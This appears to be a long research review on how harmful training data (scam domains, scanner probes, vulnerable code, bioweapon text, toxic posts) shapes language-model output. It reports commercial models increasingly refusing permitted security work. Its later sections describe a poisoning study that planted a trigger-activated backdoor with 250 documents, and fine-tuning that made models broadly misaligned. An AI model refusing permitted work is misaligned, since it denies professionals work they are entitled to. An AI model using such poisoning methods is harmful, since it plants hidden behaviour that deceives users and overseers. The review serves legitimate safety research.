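Chen and colleagues conclude that scam content has contaminated the models' training data on a large scale. Their main evidence is that models from different companies produced many of the same malicious domains. The four 2024 models had 2,029 of these domains in common, and any two of them shared at least 2,438. One would expect this overlap if each company had crawled the same public scam sites.

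But the four models also received the same prompts, many of which contained the name of the scam service. A model can turn a name into a plausible address by adding a common ending, or a prefix such as "api", even if the site was not in its training data. Four models that did this would often produce the same domain.

Chen and colleagues' worked example has this problem. Its prompt asks for code that uses a Bitcoin service whose brand name is a web address, and the models built their addresses from that name. Grok's code included a comment that the address was assumed and that the user should check it. Chen and colleagues kept the prompt in the benchmark because the resulting domain differed from the scam address they had started with, even though the prompt had supplied that domain.

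A test of three Gemma 3 models also fits this explanation. If the models were recalling addresses from training, the larger ones should do so more often. But for prompts that mentioned a scam address, the rates were 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 45.9% for the 12-billion and 45.6% for the 27-billion. For the other prompts, the rate was 31.3% for the smallest model and about 40% for the two larger ones. Memorization could explain that gap, but the smallest model also wrote shorter programs with fewer addresses of any kind.

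When given prompts without a scam address, the seven 2025 models produced 1,853 malicious domains, of which 1,105 weren't on the researchers' original lists. The models may have learned these from scam pages that the lists had missed, or they may have made up addresses that scammers happened to own. The ChatGPT incident is only a single case, but it is better evidence that an address came from training data, because the user had named only a legitimate platform and the scammers had published instructions that closely matched the request.

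Some of the addresses probably do come from training data, but the study doesn't show how many. One test would use scams that started after a model's training data ended. If the model produced their addresses about as often as those of older scams, it would have to be composing them from the prompt. Another test would remove all brand names from the prompts and measure how far the rate falls.

The code is dangerous to users whether the model memorized the address or made it up, but filtering the training data can only help with memorized addresses. Checking addresses in the finished code would catch both. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check its addresses, the rate fell from 50% to 29%.

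### Telling memorization from general knowledge

Most capable models will write a condition that is always true when asked for an example of SQL injection, like the one in Carbol and Stegrell's example. This string appears in many tutorials and probably in many guestbooks. But writing it doesn't show that a model memorized it from either, because anyone who knows a little SQL and understands the attack can work it out, and there are only a few natural ways to write such a short string.

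Prashanth and colleagues use "reconstruction" for output that a model can produce by continuing a pattern it has learned, such as counting upwards. The model can complete such a string perfectly even if the string never appeared in its training data. To show memorization, a study therefore needs to compare how well the model completes a string with how well it would have done without seeing that string in training.

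The easiest comparison is with a similar model trained on other data. Carlini and colleagues gave their test strings to GPT-2, which hadn't trained on The Pile. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and its successes were mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. So most of GPT-Neo's completions were due to its particular training data. This comparison wouldn't work for a textbook payload, because the training data of any model trained on web text almost certainly includes it.

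A stronger comparison is to remove the string and retrain the model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They collected 50-token sequences that the model could complete from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted passages that only partly matched, the share fell to about 1%.

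Most of the remaining completions in the first experiment therefore depended on near-copies or fragments that the exact search had missed. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models on fragments and got them to complete whole texts that had never appeared in one piece in the training data. Attack strings are likely to cause the same difficulty, since cheat sheets list many variants of each payload. Deleting one exact probe from a corpus would be a poor test of whether the model had learned it from the web, because close variants would remain.

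For scanner residue, the most practical test may be whether a model can predict the arbitrary part of a probe. Some default strings contain a product name or a fixed number that the attack doesn't need. Knowledge of SQL explains the rest of the string but not the choice of number. A researcher could give the model the beginning of the probe and compare the probability of the real number with that of 999 random numbers of the same form. A model that wasn't trained on the string would rank the real number first about once in a thousand tries, unless the number is a natural choice such as 1234.

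Nobody seems to have published such a test. A positive result would show that the model had memorized the string, but not where the model had seen it. With an open corpus, a researcher could search for every copy of the string and sort the copies by source. They could then check whether models also memorize strings that appear only in guestbooks and comments.

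## Vulnerable code in training sets and in what models write

Researchers have counted vulnerable files in a training set and tested model-written programs for flaws. Vulnerable code is not attack text, so these studies bear on scanner residue only indirectly. They are still useful for checking whether harmful material in training data leads to harmful output, because vulnerable code is common enough in both to measure.

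### Known flaws in The Stack v2

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, looked for flaws that programmers had already corrected somewhere. They used World of Code, a research archive of the version histories of nearly all public software projects. Identical files have the same hash, so they could look up each of the 583 million files in The Stack v2 and check whether a later change in any project had replaced that version. They then searched the commit messages for those changes for CVE numbers and words such as "fix" or "bug". This catches flawed copies in projects that never applied the fix.

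About 17% of the files had a newer version, and 17% of those newer versions came from bug fixes. By this measure, roughly 3% of the dataset, or 17 million files, had a known bug of some kind.

Jahanshahi and Mockus also give a figure of 2.36% for known CVEs. This is a share of the files that a bug fix had replaced (20,765 of 877,811, in a random sample of one in 128 changes), not of the whole dataset. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.07% of the full dataset, or 700 files per million.

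For the smaller, deduplicated version of The Stack v2, Jahanshahi and Mockus counted every such file instead of sampling. Of 87 million files, 19,944 (about 230 per million) had a newer version whose commit message mentioned a CVE, and the messages mentioned 6,947 different CVEs. Deduplication may explain part of the drop from 700 per million, but the two versions are hard to compare because the smaller should be a subset of the larger, yet the lists they worked from overlapped by only 26%.

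Both CVE rates are higher than the roughly 90 files per million that StarCoder2's developers removed as malware, but they are rough because the method treats every file in a change that mentions a CVE as vulnerable. In the sample from the full dataset, such a change replaced about 25 of the dataset's files on average, and one flaw seldom affects that many. Some of these files were probably tests, documentation or other parts of a library that the programmer was upgrading.

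The method also misses many security flaws, because many programmers fix them without mentioning a CVE and nobody has found every flaw in public code. In both versions of the dataset, more than half of the files were first revisions, and about 95% of those had never changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus take this as a sign that few people used the code, in which case few have looked for flaws in it.

The dataset's makers could have avoided most of the known flaws. Half of the changes that replaced a file were made in or before June 2020, well before the dataset's release in 2024, so many of the corrected versions were already available. Jahanshahi and Mockus do not show that using them would make a model's code safer, and they acknowledge that they assume a link between flawed data and flawed output without testing it.

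### One flaw copied for fifteen years

Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced one path traversal flaw from its apparent origin to chatbots' answers. The flaw occurs in a short program for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The program sends visitors files from a public folder but doesn't check whether the requested file is inside that folder.

The researchers searched GitHub for typical keywords and found 40,546 projects. An automatic code checker flagged 8,397 files, of which 4,489 started automatically. The researchers attacked these in isolated test environments and confirmed the flaw in 1,756. That is about 4% of the projects, but it isn't a rate for GitHub as a whole because the keywords selected for this kind of program. The true number of vulnerable projects must be higher than 1,756, because GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results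 per query and some projects that failed to start automatically were also vulnerable. The researchers started 30 popular ones by hand and found that nine had the flaw.

The oldest copy Akhoundali and colleagues found is a code snippet shared on GitHub in 2010. One reader warned about the flaw in 2012 and another in 2014, but a third then tested the program and declared it safe. The same exchange happened again in 2018. Developers usually test with a web browser, which normalizes the requested URL before sending it, so the attack seems to fail. Meanwhile, the code had spread to a copy of Mozilla's developer documentation, a Stack Overflow page with more than 758,000 views, and several programming courses. The researchers reported the flaw to 464 projects, and 63 fixed it.

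Training data from these sites would contain the flawed program many times, along with a few warnings and some confident replies that the warnings were wrong. To see how this affected chatbots, the researchers held two kinds of conversation, ten times each with eight chatbots. In one, they asked for a file server with no third-party libraries, then asked the chatbot to make it secure. In the other, they asked for a secure file server from the start. They tested every program by attacking it.

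When the request didn't mention security, 76 of 80 programs were vulnerable. After the follow-up request, 42 of 80 were still vulnerable. When the request asked for a secure program from the start, 56 of 80 were vulnerable. GPT-3.5 and one version of Microsoft's Copilot produced no secure programs in any of the three cases.

Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the chatbots learned the flaw from its many copies. This is plausible, but the test has no comparison group. The researchers ruled out third-party libraries, including ready-made file servers that contain the missing check. The obvious short solution is then unsafe, and a programmer who had never seen the 2010 snippet might well write the same thing. A second flaw that is just as tempting but rare on GitHub would have made a useful control.

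The chatbots are also several generations old. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on current models, although newer benchmarks include other path traversal tasks.

### How often models write insecure code

Work on this question began with GitHub Copilot. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave it tasks in which a serious flaw was likely, and about 40% of its programs were vulnerable. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan then compared Copilot with human developers by giving it the code leading up to vulnerabilities that developers had introduced. Copilot reproduced the flaw about a third of the time and the developer's later fix about a quarter of the time.

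*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent figures. It compares 32 models from seven companies on the *CWEval* (2025) benchmark, which has 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. None of the prompts it uses mentions security. For each task, one test checks whether the program works, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger a particular flaw. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800.

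Their main measure is the share of programs that work but fail the security test. Among the newest large models, it ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's rate had been 30% with GPT-4o. Google's rate hardly changed between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of programs that work rose from 69% to 94%, but the share that both work and pass the security test rose by about the same amount.

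Santos de Moura and colleagues found that newer models write more secure code overall in all seven families, though no family eliminated the gap. CWEval is older than most of the models, so some of the improvement could come from its tasks appearing in their training data.

Other tests give much worse results. In *BaxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, models write the complete server side of a web application, and attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a July 2026 study, funded by the security company Checkmarx, of four models on 200 tasks. Endor Labs, another security company, runs a leaderboard for coding agents based on SusVibes, an academic benchmark with 200 tasks and 77 types of flaw.

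| Test | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | Santos de Moura and colleagues |
| Two benchmarks, 200 tasks | Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83–95% | 24–36% | Lagonsin |
| SusVibes | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Cursor | 73.7% | 13.4% | Endor Labs |
| SusVibes | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 62.6% | 17.3% | Endor Labs |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of secure programs was 66% on one of the three benchmarks, at most 36% on another and 13% on the third. A rate of insecure code therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model. These benchmarks deliberately use tasks where a flaw is likely, so none of the figures is an estimate for everyday programming.

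The measured rate of flaws also depends on how they are detected. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier test of Copilot in which an automatic code checker found the expected flaw in 18% of the programs, while people reading the same programs found it in 74%. Comparing the 40% from 2021 with any current number is therefore risky.

The best figures for the newest models come from the security company Veracode, which has repeated the same kind of test since July 2025. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the October 2026 edition, which covers 18 models and four types of flaw. On average, 62% of the programs were free of the flaw being tested for, up from 56% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored highest, at 73% each. Vonk notes that Veracode doesn't give the number of tasks per flaw, so it's hard to tell how much a change of a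 few points means.

The average combines very different rates for each flaw. The models avoided weak cryptography 87% of the time and SQL injection 84%, but cross-site scripting only 18%. All three rates were about the same in July or slightly lower, so nearly all of the recent gain must have come from the fourth flaw, log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's log. Santos de Moura and colleagues, however, found that almost every working program was open to log injection, whichever model wrote it. Both results could be right, because their study used different tasks and didn't include GPT-6 or any Claude model.

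Path traversal also remains common. In the CWEval tests, at least half of the working programs that each of the newest models wrote for these tasks were vulnerable, except for those by GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But CWEval has only one or two tasks for some types of flaw, and at least one of its path traversal tasks is about unpacking archives, so the result can't show whether these models would still write the file server from 2010.

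### From flawed data to flawed output

For a flawed file to lead to a flawed program, it first has to get through cleaning, as most of the deliberately faulty code did when Zhang and colleagues ran it through StarCoder2's rules. The model then has to learn the flawed pattern at least as well as the secure one, which should depend on how common each is in the data, and a user has to ask for something that the pattern suits. Even then, the file is a cause only if the model would have written something safer without it.

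Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, come closest to observing the second stage. They used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs in Java projects and their fixes. They gave seven models the code up to the faulty line and compared the line each model wrote next with the buggy and fixed versions. Most of these bugs are not security flaws.

GPT-4o reproduced the bug exactly in 27.8% of cases and the fix exactly in 27.7%. When GPT-4o's line was closer to the bug than to the fix, it was an exact copy of the bug 83% of the time. For the other six models, that share was between 15% and 51%. Guo and colleagues report an average of 44% for all seven models, but the rates in their results table average about 37%.

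They attribute the exact copies to memorization, and their GPT-4o results provide some support for this. GPT-4o reproduced one of the two historical versions for 55.5% of the lines with a bug, but completed only 33.5% of comparable ordinary lines exactly. Some of the difference arises because a line with a bug has two versions the model could match. The rest may be because researchers have used and copied Defects4J widely. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 matched ordinary lines more often than lines with a bug.

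As with the scam addresses in generated code, though, a match doesn't prove memorization. A competent programmer wrote the buggy line at that point, so a model that imitates programmers well might write it too. The preceding code also comes from the version with the bug, which may steer the model towards the bug. An earlier paper, *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), found that Codex, the model behind the original Copilot, wrote known one-line bugs up to twice as often as the known correct code, but the same doubt applies to that result.

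Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, tested whether models warn users about vulnerable code. They gave 300 Stack Overflow questions containing such code to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, without asking about security. In half of the questions, Stack Overflow users had already noticed the flaws, and the models pointed out about 30% of them. In the other half, no user had mentioned the flaws and the researchers had altered the text, and the models pointed out about 14%. The models may have done better on the first half because they remembered the users' warnings, but those flaws may also have been easier to spot, and the alterations may have affected the results for the second half.

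### Other explanations

Many insecure answers may be due to requests that don't mention security, which a model can meet with any program that works. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested this on commercial models. When the request didn't mention security, 21.8% of their programs were safe. A general request for secure code raised this to 84.3%, and advice about the specific risk in each task raised it to 95.4%. The models could therefore have written safe versions of most of the unsafe programs.

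The effect of asking for secure code varies a lot between studies, though. In the original CWEval tests, a security instruction improved results by at most 9.8 percentage points. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that more than 13% of programs were still vulnerable after a request for secure code that included the rules of an automatic code checker. In the file server test, 70% were vulnerable despite such a request. These last failures are harder to blame on the user and look more like a gap in the model's knowledge. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) reports that models that are worse at recognising flaws also tend to write more of them, which would fit this explanation.

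The large effect in the commercial models doesn't rule out the training data as a cause either. It shows that the models can write a secure version, but not why they write the insecure one when nobody asks for security. If insecure versions are more common in public code, a model trained to predict that code would learn to write them more often. The request and the data could both be part of the cause.

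The programming language and the code in the prompt also affect how often models write vulnerable code. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 80% of working Python programs for one group of tasks loaded untrusted data unsafely, mostly with an unsafe loader that the prompt had imported. None of the JavaScript programs had this flaw, because the JavaScript library is safe by default. For a flaw in checking digital signatures, the rate was 73% in Go and 4% in Python, where the library requires the programmer to name an algorithm. They conclude that models take the shortest path that the language or the prompt offers.

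Training data may play a role here too, since a library that forces programmers to write safe code also makes the public code that models train on safer. An experiment in *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, isolated the effect of the prompt by including a vulnerable function in some prompts and the corrected version in others. The test used 200 functions with 75 types of flaw. Models seldom reproduced the flaws, and they did no better with the corrected code in the prompt than with the vulnerable code. A single bad example in the prompt therefore seems to have little effect, although an unsafe library that the program is supposed to use clearly can make a difference.

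Another possible cause is the training that follows pretraining. Developers often reward a model for writing programs that pass automatic tests. If the tests check only whether a program works, adding a security check earns no extra reward, and may lose the reward if it breaks the program. This would fit Lagonsin's report, in which the share of working answers rose from 44–61% in an earlier generation of models to 83–95%, while at most 36% were also secure.

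Some flaws in the code that newer models write also fit this explanation. In tasks where a program searches text for a user's pattern, older models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search. Their newest models treat the pattern as a small program, which is more flexible but lets an attacker use up the server's resources. It's hard to see why old flawed files would cause a mistake that the older models didn't make, though the newer models may have trained on different files.

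There is also evidence against a simple version of this explanation. The share of secure programs rose in every model family that Santos de Moura and colleagues studied, so newer training hasn't made the models' code less secure overall. Veracode's *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* found that models specialised for coding passed 51% of its security tests and general models 52%. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, such as comparing the same model before and after training that rewards only working code.

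### What could separate the causes

Comparing models from different companies can't show where a model's default behavior came from, because the models differ in data, size and later training all at once. Varying the prompt for one model can measure the effects of the request and the context, but it can't show the source of the default either.

A better test would use an open model and dataset, such as StarCoder2 and The Stack v2. For each of many flaws, a researcher could count how often the vulnerable and corrected versions occur in the training data. If the data causes the model to write vulnerable code, the model should write the vulnerable version more often for flaws where that version is more common. This would still be a correlation, since whatever leads people to make a mistake may also lead models to make it. The most direct test is to train otherwise identical models on the original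 code and on cleaned code.

Any such test also has to account for models that have memorized the published fix. Endor Labs, which runs a leaderboard, excludes tasks where a model seems to reproduce that fix instead of working out its own. Training data can evidently make a model's code look more secure as well as less secure, at least on tasks from well-known public projects.

Even a proven link between vulnerable training code and insecure output would be weak evidence that scanner residue has the same effect. A vulnerable file is an example of the kind of program a user may later request, and a model can copy the flaw along with the rest of the code. Because a probe left in a guestbook contains no program, a model has little to imitate when someone asks it to write a guestbook.

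Veracode's results also give little reason to think that exposure to attack strings makes models write less secure code. Models have probably seen many examples of both SQL injection and cross-site scripting, since both are common in scanners and tutorials. Yet they avoid SQL injection 84% of the time and cross-site scripting only 18% of the time. The gap more likely comes from how easy the safe version is to write, or how often programmers write it, than from the amount of attack text in the data.

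## Training experiments that add or remove harmful data

The most direct way to test whether harmful data changes a model is to train two models, one with the data and one without, and keep everything else the same. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with scanner probes, but researchers have removed flawed code and dangerous biology from training data and added poisoned documents and toxic forum posts.

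### Removing flawed code

For *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), Improta, Tufano and colleagues collected 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, each with a written description. They checked them with Semgrep, a tool that searches code for patterns typical of mistakes. Of its 686 rules, 582 concern security. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions (5.0%), and another 37,253 weren't valid Python. About a fifth of the flagged functions had a security flaw, most often code that loads untrusted data unsafely.

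The researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) a small version of the code model DeepSeek-Coder, once on all the functions and once on the 4.16 million without a known problem. They had the original model and both fine-tuned models write the same 551,641 functions, and checked the results with Semgrep.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on clean functions |
|---|---|---|---|
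| Functions with a problem | 7.1% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Invalid Python | 15.5% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Security issues found | about 5,150 | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| Test problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the data cut the share of functions with a problem by more than half and had no clear effect on coding ability. The share of test tasks solved fell from 51% to 50%, a difference of one or two tasks out of 164.

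Security issues fell by 45%, compared with the headline figure of 69% for all issues. About two-thirds of the overall fall came from maintainability problems, such as pointless conditions. Cleaning the data seems to have caused the drop in security issues, since fine-tuning on the full data left their number almost unchanged.

A bigger concern is that Semgrep both cleaned the training data and checked the model's output for flaws. The model may have learned to avoid the patterns Semgrep recognises while still making mistakes Semgrep misses. Improta and colleagues checked 400 of Semgrep's findings by hand and agreed with 97.75%, so false alarms are rare, but that check can't show how many flaws Semgrep overlooks. Attacking the generated programs, as Akhoundali and colleagues did with file servers, would be a better test.

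The experiment also changed only the last part of training. DeepSeek-Coder had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, presumably including plenty of flawed code. The difference made by a fairly short period of clean data is encouraging, but cleaning the whole pretraining corpus could have a larger or smaller effect.

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, also trained one model on unfiltered code and one on code without detectable vulnerabilities. The second model's code had fewer security issues and worked about as well as the first model's. Together, the two experiments make it likely that flawed training code is one cause of flawed output, which Jahanshahi and Mockus had assumed without testing.

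*TOSSS* (2026) describes filtering vulnerable code from training data at scale as challenging and suggests training on up-to-date versions of open-source software instead. Those versions would still contain flaws that nobody has fixed.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering out biology text that could help someone make a biological weapon, starting from the beginning of training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filter.

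The filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list, and the second uses a classifier to select which of those to delete. Most documents never reach the classifier, so running it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those for a final stage with higher-quality text.

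The unfiltered model correctly answered about half the questions on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, only a little better than the 46% scored by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also had the models rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

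The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge when fine-tuned on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. This was more than ten times as much text as models with the best safeguards added after training could withstand. But the filtered models could still use the knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. A model with web search might likewise look up an attack string that its training data lacked.

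EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same project, calls the small effect on other abilities surprising and concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. Removing all the security text that Suryanto and colleagues found in FineWeb would delete only 0.6% of its tokens, far less than the project's filter removed. Losing that much text would therefore probably do little harm in itself, but the model might get worse at security and perhaps at programming, which overlaps with security more than general knowledge overlaps with virology.

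Other filtering experiments have had weaker results. Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before pretraining. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%, and scores for general knowledge, code and prose held steady. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) studied protein models, which train on biological sequences. It found that filtering was effective and selective but that fine-tuning could sometimes undo it. O'Brien and colleagues' result may therefore not hold for every kind of model or data.

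All of these filters could be more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. This reduced the unwanted ability and harmed other abilities less than deleting whole documents did, and it worked better in larger models. According to the paper, much larger models might still learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past a filter.

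Token filtering would suit scanner residue in principle, because it could delete a probe from a guestbook and keep the guests' comments. But the filter would first have to detect the probe, and many probes contain no security term. In a tutorial, token filtering might delete the payload but leave the explanation of it.

### Attempts to filter cybersecurity text

The clearest recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the offensive abilities of the model, whose weights it planned to publish. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from the training corpus and from the environments it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. On the company's internal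 test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, but still did better than its predecessor.

This compares results with and without the data, but it combines two changes. Practising attacks in a reinforcement learning environment may matter much more than reading about them, and Moonshot hasn't published separate results for each. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also infers that the model has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the base may have learned from security text before Moonshot filtered anything, which could explain why the score fell by only about a tenth.

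ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that, while training Claude Opus 4.7 (released earlier in 2026), it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic didn't say whether this involved filtering data. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi judged the model's cyber abilities similar to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

Some developers mention filtering only for other purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data. It also mentions plans for filters for individual harms but doesn't name cybersecurity.

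Any such filter needs a definition of dangerous security knowledge, but the boundary is unclear even in WMDP-Cyber, the usual benchmark for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that reviewers manually checked 128 WMDP-Cyber questions and judged 20 of them harmless, including one that asks which command changes a file's permissions. A filter that removed everything related to the 128 questions would also remove basic lessons in using a computer.

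### A backdoor from 250 documents

Experiments that add harmful data give a better idea of how little can be enough to affect a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

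The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested. It worked on the largest model even though that model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which reduced the poisoned share of tokens from 0.0035% to 0.00016%. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models much harder to poison.

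Material that makes up a small share of a corpus is therefore not necessarily harmless. In the largest model's data, the poison made up 1.6 tokens per million. Carbol and Stegrell found general SQL errors on 34 pages per million. If the error message makes up 5% of such a page, these errors account for about 1.7 tokens per million, almost the same share as the poison.

This result is hard to reconcile with the *Hubble* experiments, where the same number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus. Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size along with the amount of data, which may explain part of the difference because larger models learn more from each example. However, they also trained their two smaller model sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text and got similar results. The difference in task may matter more, since a model has to retain every token of a passage to reproduce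 it word for word, while a backdoor is a single rule that many different documents demonstrate.

The experiment is limited as evidence about attacks on real products. In a separate test with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also tested only simple behaviours, and a backdoor that makes a model write code with a particular security flaw might need more examples.

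### Why scanner residue is different

Each poisoned document pairs the same trigger with the same kind of response. If the trigger is rare enough, hardly any ordinary text pairs it with a different kind.

A model has no consistent response to learn from a scanner's default test string, because the text after the string varies. On one site it may be a comment about a sunset, and on another the page footer. The string itself could in principle serve as a trigger, because it is unusual and appears on many sites. Probes that contain random markers don't provide a consistent trigger either.

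Database errors are a partial exception, since a page may show a failed query followed by the same standard message every time. A model could well learn to follow such a query with that message, as a real database would. Guestbooks that scanners have filled with test strings might also teach a model to continue a probe with more probes. That output would be strange, but it would probably seldom matter to someone who hadn't typed a probe.

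Some live malicious content is closer to the poisoning experiment. In Chen and colleagues' ChatGPT example, the scammers' documentation paired an ordinary programming request with a malicious address, so it had a recognisable trigger and a consistent response. Unlike in the experiment, legitimate documentation gives competing addresses for the same request, so Souly and colleagues' threshold of between 100 and 250 documents may be too low for this case.

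### Insecure code and wider misbehaviour

Training on harmful examples can also affect a model's behaviour on other subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code. The models then wrote insecure code themselves and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

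Secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. The second result suggests that a tutorial's explanation of why code is insecure can change what a model learns from it, and that a filter should consider the text around attack code before deleting it.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of vulnerable code in a pretraining corpus. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished assistants on a concentrated set of examples in which the assistant itself wrote the flawed code. In pretraining, a flawed file is one of hundreds of millions, and nothing marks its author as an assistant that has failed a user. A stray scanner probe resembles those examples even less, because it isn't a response to anyone's request.

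### What defenders would lose

Removing attack text also affects people who defend computer systems. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports that commercial models increasingly refuse to help security professionals, even those who have the product owner's permission. The chief scientist of the security company NCC Group argues that it is almost impossible to confirm a flaw without trying to reproduce it. Researchers build a controlled attack to see how serious the flaw is, then run it again to check that the fix works.

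Those refusals come from safeguards on finished models, which developers can relax. Anthropic and OpenAI both have programmes that give verified professionals access to models with fewer refusals. Filtering before pretraining is less flexible because the model never learns the material, so relaxing safeguards can't make it available to those professionals. For models that stay on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the training data and letting only trusted users' models consult a database of the missing knowledge.

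Filtering may harm legitimate work mostly in the filtered field. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left many viral proteins out of its training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), this made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its performance on other proteins. By analogy, a model trained without attack text might do well on general benchmarks but fail to recognise an attack in a server log.

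Like RedSage, *MiST* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains models on a large security corpus between pretraining and fine-tuning. It also filters the corpus, but to remove benchmark questions and answers, so that test scores measure skill rather than recall.

The argument for keeping attack text applies much less to scanner residue. Defenders can get labeled examples of probes from cheat sheets, scanner code or server logs, while the probes left in guestbooks are unlabeled.

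### When bad data makes correction easier

There is also experimental support for keeping some harmful data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens from C4. They added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language, which made up 0% to 25% of the training data depending on the version. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so any difference between the models came from the added posts.

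More toxic data made the models better at recognising toxic text. It also made them write more of it at first, but made later corrections more effective. The table gives average toxicity on one of the two tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
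| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Li and colleagues think it works better after training on toxic text because the model has formed a clearer internal concept of toxicity, so steering interferes less with everything else. Strong steering still made the 4chan-trained model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. But weak steering of that model produced less toxic output than strong steering of the clean model, and harmed its predictions less.

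The best share of harmful data in these experiments was about 10%, and Li and colleagues say developers should determine the share by testing. Security text makes up far less than that of FineWeb, so even if attack text had the same effect as the harmful data in these experiments, a typical corpus might contain too little of it to help.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a possible reason why filtering worked in their experiment but can backfire with toxicity. Filtering, they suggest, can keep a model from learning precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents. Toxicity is more of a tendency, because a model can be rude without knowing any particular fact, and toxic examples may help it learn what to avoid.

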